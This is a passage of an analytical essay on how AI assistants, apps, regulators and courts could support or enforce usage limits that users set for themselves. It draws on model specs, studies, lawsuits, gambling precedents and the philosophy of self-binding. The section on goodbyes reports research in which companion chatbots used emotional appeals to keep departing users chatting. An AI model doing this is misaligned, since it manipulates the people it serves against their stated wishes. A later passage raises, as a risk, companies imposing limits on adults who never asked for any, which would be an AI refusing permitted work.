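| ChatGPT break reminder | OpenAI | A pop-up with a "Keep chatting" button |
| ChatGPT quiet hours | A parent | The teenager cannot use ChatGPT |
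| Character.AI daily cap (late 2025) | Character.AI | No more open-ended chat for minors that day |

The only restrictions in the table that can stop someone are set by a company or a parent, and adults can ignore any of the limits they set for themselves.

### Reminders that laws require

Some laws require chatbots to show reminders during long conversations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also covers adults and sets the same three-hour interval, but the reminder only has to say that the user is not communicating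 with a human.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published a stricter draft for comment. It would require human-like AI services to show a pop-up after two hours of continuous use, suggesting a pause, whatever the user's age. Services that offer emotional companionship would also have to stop promptly when the user asked to leave.

These intervals are long compared with most people's sessions with an assistant. Even the heaviest user in the experiment by OpenAI and MIT would rarely have seen a reminder that appears after two or three hours. The rules are meant for very long sessions with a companion. They do not require a company to let adults set their own limits or to honor the limits they set.

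### A limit in the app

A self-set limit can be a timer on the user's account. The company's servers receive the time and account of every message, so they can apply "no chatting after 11 pm" exactly and count messages without error. Time spent chatting is harder to measure, because the company has to decide whether to count the ten minutes someone spends reading a long answer, or the time they leave the window open while they cook dinner.

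The app can also refuse to pass a message on to the model. It can hold the film question for fifteen minutes or until morning. Companies already block messages this way when a customer uses up a plan allowance, so they could offer a hard limit or an override delay to adults who ask for one without developing new technology. They may not have a commercial reason to do so.

A user can get around such a timer by opening a second account or using another company's assistant. ChatGPT also works without signing in, and a timer on the account can't count that use.

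The timer's main weakness is that it can't distinguish messages by content. To apply a rule such as "no work questions after eleven", the app needs a model to classify messages as work or not. Anthropic already does something similar for the monthly recap, and warns users that the proportions may occasionally be inaccurate. Misclassifying a question about a colleague's birthday present as work does no harm in a recap, but under an enforced limit it would lock the user out.

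### A limit the model remembers

The user can also tell the model about the limit in conversation, as in the 11 pm case. Models are good at recognising things that timers can't, such as a question about somebody's ex, or a few words of nonsense that a student has typed to get past a "make me try first" rule. But they have trouble with nearly everything else enforcement requires.

A language model composes each reply from the text the app gives it, which includes the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, and any extras such as the date or stored memories. If the app doesn't include the time, the model has to guess, which may be why Claude told one user to rest at 8:30 in the morning. The model also does nothing between messages, so it can't detect when an eleven o'clock limit passes or close the chat window. It can add up the minutes a user has spent in an evening only if each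 message carries a time. Once the limit is reached, the model can only decline to answer the next question.

Memory is the next obstacle, because an assistant can follow Sunday's instruction on Tuesday only if the app includes it in Tuesday's conversation. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a July 2026 change that makes this easier. Claude's memory used to be a summary that was a day behind, and is now a set of separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. One entry could hold the user's rule, including the request "and don't let me talk you out of it".

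But Claude can update a memory entry in conversation, so the user can change a remembered limit by asking. They could also turn memory off or start an incognito chat. Each of these takes a few seconds, so the limit is about as easy to get past as a pop-up with a "Continue" button, unless the model resists.

A model may fail to keep to a rule over a long exchange, even when the rule is in its context. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built to lead people through a fixed series of steps. Models tend to drift during long structured conversations, and written instructions alone did not manage the process well, so a server kept a record of the current step. When the model judged that the user had completed a step, it sent the server a request to move on. The server checked the request before advancing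 the conversation, and every participant reached the end.

Their chatbot used a model from late 2024, and newer ones probably drift less. The division of labour would still suit self-set limits. The model could detect the user's request for a limit on Sunday, prompt for any missing details, and pass the result to the server. On Tuesday the server would check the clock and hold the reply. The user could still argue with the model, but it would be unable to lift the limit. For a limit on topics, the model would still have to check each question.

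### How developers tell models to handle conflicting instructions

Even a model with a clock and a perfect memory would have to choose between enforcing a limit the user set on Sunday and answering a question on Tuesday that breaks it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should make such choices.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. In the February 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's platform rules came first, followed by the app developer's instructions, the user's instructions, default guidelines, and untrusted text. Sunday's rule and Tuesday's question both come from the user, so they rank equally, and the tie is broken by explicitness first, then recency.

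The order in which the model applies the tie-breaks matters. Sunday's rule is explicit, while a question about a film only implies that the user wants an exception. If explicitness comes first, the model should keep to the rule until the user says outright that they want to drop it, and then follow the later instruction. This limit would help a user who had forgotten it, but a tempted user could remove it by typing "ignore that".

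An app developer could avoid the tie by copying Sunday's rule into the developer's instructions, where it would outrank anything the user typed on Tuesday. The user would need to have agreed to this, since otherwise the developer would be giving a passing remark more authority than the user intended.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised spec has an updated chain of command and a new subsection, "consider context carefully", about how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. This guidance should give a remembered limit some weight even when the user does not repeat it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond their specific instructions and use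 good judgement where those instructions don't settle the matter.

One of the five values is human agency, strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Like the autonomy that Anthropic asks Claude to respect, it supports both Sunday's choice and Tuesday's. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the assistant. This created a similar tension, because a self-set limit is a customisation that restricts what the same user can do later.

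Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, so some preference for later instructions has probably survived. A user who argues against their own rule at 11:40 pm is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

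Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on a ranking. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what a person wants, to consider their final goals as well as their immediate desires, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If Claude asked at 11:40 pm whether the user wanted an exception to the rule, it would also be reminding them of the rule. Anthropic also says that unnecessary clarifying questions make Claude annoying, so Claude should presumably ask once rather than before every reply.

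One reason Anthropic gives for preferring firm rules to judgement is that, without a firm commitment, people may have an incentive to manipulate the model. Anthropic is explaining its own rules for Claude, but the reason also applies well to limits that users set for themselves. If Claude will drop the 11 pm limit for a good enough reason, a user who wants to keep chatting has an incentive to invent one, and Claude can't check whether the airline really cancelled their flight.

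The constitution gives clearer guidance on limits that concern skills. Anthropic does not want Claude to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. But Anthropic makes an exception for people who have told Claude they want to get better at something themselves. A student who has asked Claude to "make me try first" has said so, which gives Claude a good reason to ask for an attempt before it answers, even if the student has skipped that step today.

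Honesty restricts how a model can enforce a limit. Anthropic wants Claude to almost never lie, and to say so when it declines to help instead of quietly giving a worse answer. At 11:40 pm, Claude therefore couldn't claim to be down for maintenance, or give dull answers on purpose until the user went to bed. It would have to say that it was declining because of the user's limit, which invites the user to argue about the limit.

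### Limits in other software

Phone settings and website blockers work outside the assistant, so one timer can cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together. They measure how long each app or site is open and can close it. Users can tap past Apple's Screen Time, but not a strict block in Freedom. Users can get around either one by switching to a device where it isn't set up.

These tools also miss assistants built into other products. Blocking ChatGPT's website doesn't block AI answers in a search engine or AI drafting in a word processor, and few people could block the search engine or word processor as well.

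At least one tool, ArchieCode's Chrome extension *LLM Limit*, is made specifically for AI and counts prompts instead of minutes. The user sets a daily limit on prompts or responses, can see how many they have used, and gets a notification as they approach the limit. The extension also slows them down with timers and cat videos, and lets them whitelist sites.

Counting prompts would catch someone who asks 25 one-minute questions a day and so stays under a half-hour limit. But a question about what to have for lunch would count the same as a prompt that sets an agent to work for the whole afternoon. A browser extension also can't count the prompts someone sends from their phone, and the user can turn it off in the browser's settings. The extension's developer doesn't claim to have tested whether it changes how people use AI.

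### An assistant that watches the screen

Software outside the assistant could also judge content if it could read the screen. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a program, Intent Assistant, to help people who get distracted at their computers.

A session starts when the user types what they intend to do. If they type only "study", the program asks up to two questions to clarify, such as which subject and what materials. While they work, a language model looks at a screenshot, the title of the program in use and the web address every two seconds. It compares these with the stated intention and gives a score from 0 (fully in line) to 1 (not at all in line). If the user has gone off task, they see a polite notification that they can dismiss. They can also tell the program when it is wrong.

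This lets the program distinguish a lecture on YouTube from a music video, which an ordinary blocker can't do. It also has no fixed definition of productive activity. If someone says they plan to rest and watch videos, the program treats an open work document as the distraction.

Choi and colleagues tested Intent Assistant with 22 people for three weeks. Each person spent one week with Intent Assistant, one with a simple reminder of the intention they had typed, and one with a program that only recorded their activity. People were off task 10.4% of the time with Intent Assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminder.

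A language model also measured the improvement, so part of it may come from people learning what the model flags. Participants' own ratings of how well they had kept to their intentions also improved, but only slightly, from 4.23 with the reminder to 4.44 with Intent Assistant. They did not rate Intent Assistant's overall support significantly higher than the reminder's (3.75 against 3.56, p = 0.27). Several thought that typing an intention was useful in itself because it made them decide what they were about to do.

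Participants found Intent Assistant more disruptive than the reminder. In interviews, nine of the 22 complained about its interruptions, while two complained about the reminder's. Some participants also worried about privacy. One turned the program off whenever they handled payments, and another was uneasy that it had read their messages to friends well enough to tell them not to get distracted.

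The program's accuracy also suggests that it should stick to notifications. It judged correctly 88% of the time on a test set of about 77 hours of computer use. A wrong notification takes a second to dismiss, but a program that locked the screen based on the same judgements would often lock out people who were working. In interviews before the design stage, most people who had tried existing tools were unhappy with rigid rules. One had switched off a blocker to practise English on YouTube, and then wasted more time there.

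Choi and colleagues' method would be easy to apply to chatbot overuse, though they did not study it. Someone could type "write this letter without AI", and the program could send a notification if they opened ChatGPT. This would work for every assistant on the computer and would distinguish writing letters from calculating taxes, but the user would have to let a program capture everything on the screen.

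### A chatbot that helps people plan

People also need help earlier, when they decide what the limit should be. Schimpf and colleagues built a chatbot to test whether AI could help people set better goals of any kind, from running a marathon to learning to program. They randomly assigned 543 British adults to one of five versions. The simplest explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then let people write their own. The second guided them step by step with fixed messages. The other three added personalised examples, feedback on what was missing, or both.

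In the psychological theory the researchers used, a good plan has an "if–then" form, in which the person will do a certain thing if a certain situation arises. Raters scored the plans from 0 to 4. The average was 0.85 with the plainest version of the chatbot, 2.11 with step-by-step guidance, and 3.29 when the chatbot also gave feedback. Goals also became more specific, with scores rising from 2.15 to 3.41 on a similar scale. Adding personalised examples to the guidance, without feedback, did not improve the results.

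By this standard, "no chatting after 11 pm" is a poor plan, because the user hasn't decided what should happen if they try to chat anyway. A chatbot that gives feedback would ask about this when the user sets the limit. The user could then choose a reminder, a fifteen-minute delay or a lock until morning, and the assistant would have an instruction to follow if the user came back after 11.

People who used the version with every feature made better plans but reported less intention to act on them than people who used the plainest version, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.005). Their average commitment to the goal was also lower, at 3.96 out of 5 against 4.22, but the evidence for this is less clear. In the study's statistical test, the difference was only 0.10 and not significant (p = 0.127), which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

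Schimpf and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower commitment. Once the chatbot had got people to specify a date and an amount, they may have realised how much work they were taking on, or felt that the goal was no longer quite their own. The researchers add that being less committed could protect people from holding on to a goal that doesn't suit them.

This could be an advantage with self-set limits. Many gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study accepted contracts they cannot have wanted, and a few pointed questions might have led them to decline. The same questions could also put off someone whom a limit would have helped. The experiment can't show which effect matters more, because the researchers asked about intentions right after the conversation and did not check later who reached their goals.

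## Do companies have reason to make usage limits work?

A company that earns more when people stay longer may prefer a limit that looks helpful but changes little. Kentucky accuses TikTok of building one. In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for minors, who could easily bypass it or turn it off. According to Kentucky's complaint, as described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok tested the limit's prompt and found that average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

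The complaint alleges that TikTok judged the feature by three measures, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". TikTok also allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee who said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention.

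Teenagers' measured use fell by 1.4% with TikTok's feature. The threshold for a redesign was a 10% drop, or about 11 minutes a day. Adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut their use by 16% when they could set their own limits. If TikTok's feature had worked as well for teenagers, it would have passed that threshold.

TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". It pointed to safeguards it had introduced voluntarily, including the default screen-time limit. The documents became public only because Kentucky redacted them badly and a radio station could copy the hidden text, so readers have seen the passages that the state's lawyers chose. "Revisit the design" could also mean something more innocent than weakening the feature. Missing context does not explain the usage figures as easily, and TikTok did not offer different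 ones in its statement.

Nebraska has made similar allegations. According to its Attorney General's *Released Excerpts from Internal TikTok Documents*, TikTok knew that people easily got around some of its safety features or seldom used them, but still considered them good talking points with policymakers. If this is right, public pressure gave TikTok a reason to offer limits but little reason to make them effective, since outsiders couldn't see the test results.

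### Limits run by gambling companies

Online gambling is probably the closest precedent for a company enforcing limits that its customers set on themselves. A casino earns what its customers lose, yet many regulators require casinos to let customers cap their deposits or ban themselves.

Few customers set a cap when it is optional. *Real Limits in the Virtual World* (Nelson et al., 2008) studied about 47,000 customers of the betting site bwin and found that about 1% had used its self-limit feature. Those who did later placed fewer bets but did not stake less on each one. Some may have set a limit when their gambling was at its worst and would have cut down anyway.

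Reminding people to set limits helps only a little. Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, tested messages that encouraged customers of Australian betting sites to set a deposit limit. Fewer than 1% of those who received a message set a limit, though this was several times the rate among customers who received none.

Asking people at the right moment raises take-up much more, but may not reduce their losses. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (2019), Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring randomly assigned 4,328 online slot-machine customers to see a prompt to set a deposit limit, either at registration or around their first deposit, or to see no prompt. Prompted customers were much more likely to set a limit, but they lost about as much over the next 90 days as the control group. Customers chose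 the amount themselves, and a limit above what someone would have deposited anyway has no effect. A company could therefore report high take-up of a tool that doesn't reduce losses.

Some gambling operators, such as Norway's state-owned Norsk Tipping, require every customer to set a maximum loss. Norsk Tipping also tells customers when they have used 80% of it. *The Effect of Loss-Limit Reminders on Gambling Behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) found that customers who received this message then gambled less than similar customers who did not. The message may have helped, but the study did not assign it at random, and someone who has used 80% of a hard limit can lose only the remaining 20% that month.

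Under British gambling rules, a customer can lower a deposit limit immediately but has to wait at least 24 hours and then confirm before raising it. Like the next-day rule in Phone Dashboard, this delay keeps the customer from raising the limit in the middle of a losing streak.

Gamblers who want to stop altogether can exclude themselves, usually for months or longer. Sweden's national register, Spelpaus, applies to every licensed operator, so people can't simply open an account with a licensed competitor. But a register can't block unlicensed sites, and more than a third of the self-excluded people surveyed in *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?* (Håkansson and Henzel, 2020) said they had gambled anyway.

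Gambling companies can therefore enforce hard limits on adults who ask for them, and they do so when the law requires it. The case for such laws is stronger in gambling, where someone can lose their rent money in one evening. A casino's incentive to let people exceed their limits is also simpler than an AI company's, because some of an assistant's heaviest users cost the company money.

### What another hour of chatting is worth to the company

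How a limit affects a company's profits depends on how the user pays. With a flat subscription, another hour of chatting brings in no extra revenue but adds to computing costs. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 and chats for 20 hours each month, and each hour costs the company 50 cents. The company makes a profit of $10 a month from this person. If 5% of such subscribers cancel each month, they stay for 20 months on average, and the company makes an average of $200 from each.

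Now suppose a self-set limit cuts their use to 16 hours. Monthly profit rises to $12, but the company comes out ahead only if cancellations stay below 6% a month. At 6%, each subscriber brings in $12/0.06 = $200, the same as without the limit. If users like the limit and cancellations fall to 4%, each subscriber brings in $300.

Even when it charges a flat fee, a company may not gain from making usage limits work. In this invented example, it saves $2 a month on computing but could easily lose more than that if people who use the assistant less decide to stop paying for it. The company can also control its costs through its own usage allowances, which stop the most expensive subscribers whether or not they want to stop.

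When a customer buys extra usage and pays for each additional task, a limit directly reduces the company's revenue. Paying each time also gives the customer a reason to stop, even without a limit. Business customers may insist on a spending cap because each task costs them money, but a spending cap isn't much help to someone who wants to write their own letters.

Advertising creates the clearest conflict, because a free user who keeps chatting can see more ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ads now appear on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, and that OpenAI selects them by the topic of the current conversation, not by past chats or memories. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), less than 200 days after their launch the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

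ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is less than a dollar per user per year. The figure is higher for users who see ads, since many subscribers don't see any, and the business is growing quickly. But an ad next to a conversation about which mattress to buy is probably worth much more than one next to a late-night chat about a film. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents advertising as most useful when people are close to a decision. A limit on idle chat might therefore cost OpenAI less than the same limit would cost TikTok, whose feed can show ads between any two videos.

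OpenAI has also made it easier to keep chatting for free. In August 2026 it removed the cap on text messages for free accounts but kept limits on features such as image generation and voice, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. *Végtelenített ChatGPT* (2026), an article for parents on the Hungarian site Képernyőidő, points out that the old cap stopped children who had chatted too much. No user chose that cap, and many will be glad it is gone. OpenAI switched free users to a new, faster model at the same time, so lower computing costs may explain the change as well as advertising does.

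### Coming back every day

OpenAI has said that its goal isn't to hold people's attention, but it counts return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In its account of its business model, it says daily and weekly user numbers keep reaching record highs.

Return visits are a better measure of usefulness than minutes spent, because someone who gets a quick answer, leaves, and comes back later counts as a success. But people also return out of habit, and a person who regrets opening ChatGPT every night looks the same in the data as one who is pleased with it.

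Some self-set limits affect the number of daily users more than others. A user who limits themselves to half an hour a day can still return every day, and so can a student who has to attempt each question before asking for help. A user who gives up ChatGPT at weekends lowers the number on Saturday and Sunday. If OpenAI's teams work to increase that number, they have more reason to help people shorten their visits than to help them skip whole days.

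A company with strict limits could also lose users to a competitor without helping them cut down, since they can easily open another assistant. Meta made this argument about teenagers in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), saying that when one app restricts them, "they simply move to another".

On the other hand, a limit can attract customers. In *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm?*, Desmarais describes research by the psychologist Christian Montag on paying for social media instead of seeing ads. People were mostly unwilling to pay, but more willing after learning that a subscription model could reduce their screen time. No law required Anthropic to introduce its break reminders and quiet hours, and it may have done so because it expects some customers to value them. If so, it has a reason to offer limits that people like, but those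 limits may not change what people do late at night.

### Apps that answer a goodbye with an appeal to stay

Some companion apps pressure users to stay, which is the opposite of helping them limit their use. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot used an emotional appeal or another tactic to delay the user's departure. It might say that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something they would miss, or suggest that it would suffer without them. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can be built without these tactics.

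The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased activity after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. Because most people stop at goodbye, a few extra messages are enough to produce that ratio. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they enjoyed the conversation.

Some of the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app or criticise it to others. In the subscription example, a company that gained an extra hour of use this way would pay for the computing and might lose the customer. An app that depends on ads or on impressive usage figures could still find the tactics worthwhile. A company that tests replies only by how long people stay would probably adopt them without noticing the damage.

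Saying goodbye to a chatbot is close to setting a limit, since the user has decided to stop and the chatbot can make stopping easier or harder. An assistant that answers "it's eleven, I should go" by hinting at something interesting doesn't even honour that limit. Companies can fix this easily, because they only have to stop the assistant from discouraging users who want to leave. The behaviour is also harder to justify on commercial grounds than refusing to build a lock, since some users would dislike a lock.

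### Prompts and default limits

The mildest remedy is to require companies to ask users whether they want a limit. Asking preserves the user's choice, and people set many more limits when experimenters guide them through it. But the slot-machine trial shows that more people may set limits without changing their behavior. The company would also choose the prompt's wording, timing and suggested limits, and could make "Not now" the easiest answer. Very frequent prompts can also put people off, as they did in the HabitLab study.

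Default limits reach people who would never open a settings page. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2% of users adopted some of the company's optional safety tools and fewer than 1% of young American users were under parental supervision. KGI concludes that safer options protect young people best when young people don't have to look for them.

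Meta agreed to strict defaults for teenagers in August 2026, when it settled child safety claims by most American states without admitting wrongdoing. Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent permits more, and the apps block them from midnight to 6 am, though they can still send direct messages. Time on multiple accounts counts toward the limit if Meta detects them. An expert interviewed in Harvard's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thinks a determined teenager could still get around the rules.

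*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of its settlement only if its competitors accept equivalent obligations, in which case it will also tighten its own time limits. This condition is meant to address the problem of people moving to other apps, and could stop companies from competing to be the least restrictive. But in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) says she knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. She argues that such private deals give affected users, including children, no chance to challenge them, and do major harm to free expression, privacy and competition.

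Some of the loss of privacy comes from checking ages. A rule that applies only to teenagers requires a company to find out which users are teenagers, and Lawfare warns that collecting this information about every user threatens people's ability to use the internet anonymously. A default for adults would avoid that check, but it would have to be easy to remove to leave the choice to the user. TikTok's 60-minute prompt was a default of this kind, and it apparently reduced use by a minute and a half.

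### Independent tools and published results

Another remedy is to let someone else run the limit. The developer of a phone or browser blocker loses nothing when people spend less time with ChatGPT. It may avoid being very strict because it wants people to keep its app, but its interests are closer to the user's than those of a company that sells ads in the chat.

A blocker usually needs access to the assistant to judge topics or hold individual messages. Requiring companies to provide that access would help, but a blocker that reads every conversation is a serious privacy risk. A shared register like Spelpaus would need less information about what people say, but it would have to identify them on every assistant, which seems excessive for someone who only wants to stop chatting at eleven.

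Companies could instead keep their own tools and publish how well they work. TikTok measured the effect of its prompt to within half a minute, and an AI company could do the same by offering a limit to a random group of users. Users could then judge whether the limit works from figures such as how many people set one and still have it three months later, how often they override it, and how much less they use the assistant than people who weren't offered one.

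Under Meta's settlement, an independent auditor will have access to the company's systems and internal data, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states seem obliged to keep the audit reports confidential. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta, wants "effectiveness obligations" based on harm measured by someone other than Meta.

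Published figures could also be misleading. Some users who appear to have cut back might have switched to another assistant, and a fall in minutes of use is the wrong way to judge a try-first rule. A company that has to show a large reduction might make its limits so annoying that people who need the assistant for work are worse off. Asking users a month later whether the limit did what they wanted would reveal some of these problems, although people who had given up on the limit would be less likely to answer.

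### Lawsuits over addictive design

Liability changes a company's calculation more directly, because the company may have to pay for harm its product causes. The best-known case is K.G.M. v. Meta, brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded her almost $6 million, according to QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026). A day earlier, a Santa Fe jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating New Mexico's consumer protection laws.

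The Los Angeles verdict isn't final. A judge refused to overturn it, Law360 reports in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta then appealed. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the appeal as challenging the jury's conclusion that Meta had tried to get young people hooked and ignored the harm this might do them.

Six million dollars is trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar claims would not be. The prospect of such claims probably contributed to the settlements of the following months. *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (CNA, 2026) describes one between TikTok and Alabama, which includes a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and pauses after 15 minutes of use. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's settlement is also a warning to AI developers,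 because they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat young users.

These cases are a weak guide to what a company owes an adult who set their own limit. K.G.M. was a child when she started, and a court may be more reluctant to blame the company when an adult chooses to click "Continue" at 11:40 pm. An adult might have a better claim if the company promised a lock that would hold until morning and then let them through, because the company would have made a false statement about its product.

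Liability could also lead cautious companies not to measure whether their limits work, since TikTok's measurement of its own prompt became evidence against it. A rule that requires every company to run and publish such tests would remove that option. Companies that fear lawsuits might also impose limits on adults who never asked for any, because refusing a late-night conversation usually costs less than being sued over one.

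### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Union is trying to regulate addictive design without waiting for individual users to prove harm. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out the European Commission's February 2026 objections under the Act to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

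The Commission also found that TikTok's screen-time tools did not seem to help users reduce and control their use, because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". It said parental controls might fail because they demand time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, including at night, phase out features such as infinite scroll, and change its recommendations. By this standard, offering a limit isn't enough if users can dismiss it without thinking.

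TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual turnover. The Commission issued another preliminary finding in July, about the visibility of minors' accounts, and a third on 6 November, about the risk that TikTok's "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of content that harms their well-being. TikTok rejects the third finding too, but had not yet formally responded in mid-November, according to Dittmer (2026) in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*.

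Dittmer, whose article draws on Amnesty International research, supports the case but thinks the process is too slow. Platforms write their own risk assessments, and regulators then have to prove that those assessments are inadequate without having set clear standards first. She wants binding design standards that companies must show they meet. For usage limits, a company would have to show that its tool works before claiming credit for it.

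However, a standard based on friction could work badly for an assistant. Feeds rarely contain anything urgent, so a compulsory pause does little harm there, but the same pause could interrupt someone asking an assistant what to do about a sick child. A regulator could avoid this by requiring companies to offer adults a limit with a real delay and letting each user decide whether to switch it on. Companies would then have to build a feature they have little commercial reason to build.

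## When should an earlier choice prevail over what the user asks for now?

Ulysses told his crew to keep him tied to the mast while the Sirens sang, but when he heard the song he frowned at them to untie him. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which order to follow. The answer is easy in the poem, because the Sirens' meadow is heaped with the bones of men who stayed to listen. A user who sets a limit on Sunday and then wants to talk about a film at 11:40 pm on Tuesday is not risking death, so an assistant needs some other reason to enforce the earlier choice.

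### The case for letting people bind themselves

The social theorist Jon Elster based a general account of self-binding on the story of Ulysses. His *Ulysses Revisited* (2009) describes how people restrict their own choices to guard against passion, changes in their preferences, and two kinds of inconsistency over time. They remove an option, make it harder or more expensive to choose, delay access to it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists.

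Verbeek (2007) explains why Elster thinks Ulysses needs a rope as well as a firm resolution. For Elster, preferring one thing to another means choosing it when both are on offer. If Ulysses will prefer the Sirens once he hears them, he will go to them, whatever he resolved beforehand. All he can do beforehand is reduce his later options, which is how Elster defines committing oneself. An assistant's honouring a limit or reminding the user of it would not count as commitment, because both leave every option open. Elster seems too pessimistic about willpower, since people sometimes keep a resolution they badly want to break, but his account fits the user who remembers the 11 pm rule and types anyway.

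Schelling argues that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself. The law allows this when the promise is to somebody else. A borrower can make a binding promise to repay, which is why anyone lends to them. But people can't make a legally binding promise to themselves. A guest at a weight-loss camp can't authorise the management to hold them there if they later ask to leave. The guest can agree to pay only if the camp succeeds in keeping them, but can't sue it for letting them go. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law, though he wasn't sure that filling it would be wise. An assistant could fill a small part of it without courts or locked doors, because it only has to withhold a reply.

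In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) argues that we should respect even choices we think are bad, because autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values, though some will waste the chance. He calls this the integrity view. He is unconvinced by the alternative explanation, that people usually know their own interests best, because we also respect choices that people themselves think are bad for them, such as those of a smoker who would rather not smoke.

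Dworkin thinks that what someone decided while competent should govern their care once dementia has destroyed their capacity to direct their own life, even if they now ask for the opposite. He calls this precedent autonomy. He accepts its harsh implication that if a person signed a document refusing life-prolonging treatment and later, with severe dementia, pleads for it, respecting their autonomy requires doctors to withhold it. He allows that doctors might have other reasons to give the treatment, such as humanity.

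However, Dworkin thinks that a competent person's present request should prevail over an earlier choice, which counts against the 11 pm rule. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a formal refusal of blood transfusions, meant to hold even if he later begs for one out of weakness. The man wants "to be tied to the mast of his faith". If he then needs blood to survive and pleads for it, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled the next day. The refusal should prevail only if he is no longer competent, for instance because of the accident that made the transfusion necessary. Dworkin adds in a note that giving in to great temptation can itself be an exercise of autonomy.

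The user at 11:40 pm may be tired and enjoying the conversation, but they are clearly competent. If Dworkin is right, Sunday's instruction doesn't override Tuesday's request just because the user will regret breaking the limit.

### Why the earlier choice has no built-in authority

Schelling opens his lecture with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg, and Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, but then he noticed that he was judging it while in no pain. He found the same bias in his view of people who won't get out of bed. "I write only when I am awake", he says, so his lecture leaves out how he sees things when he would rather stay in bed. Anyone who designs usage limits during office hours has the same bias, because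 they are judging the limits in a different state from a user who wants to keep going at 11:40 pm.

Elster proposed that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which typically thinks only about the present episode. By this standard, Sunday's user is the authentic one. Schelling mentions the idea in a footnote but concludes that both selves can be authentic, in which case the helper must be fair to two selves with opposite needs. Planning is also a poor guide to which self deserves support. Someone with anorexia may plan carefully how to avoid eating, and few bystanders would side with the self that plans.

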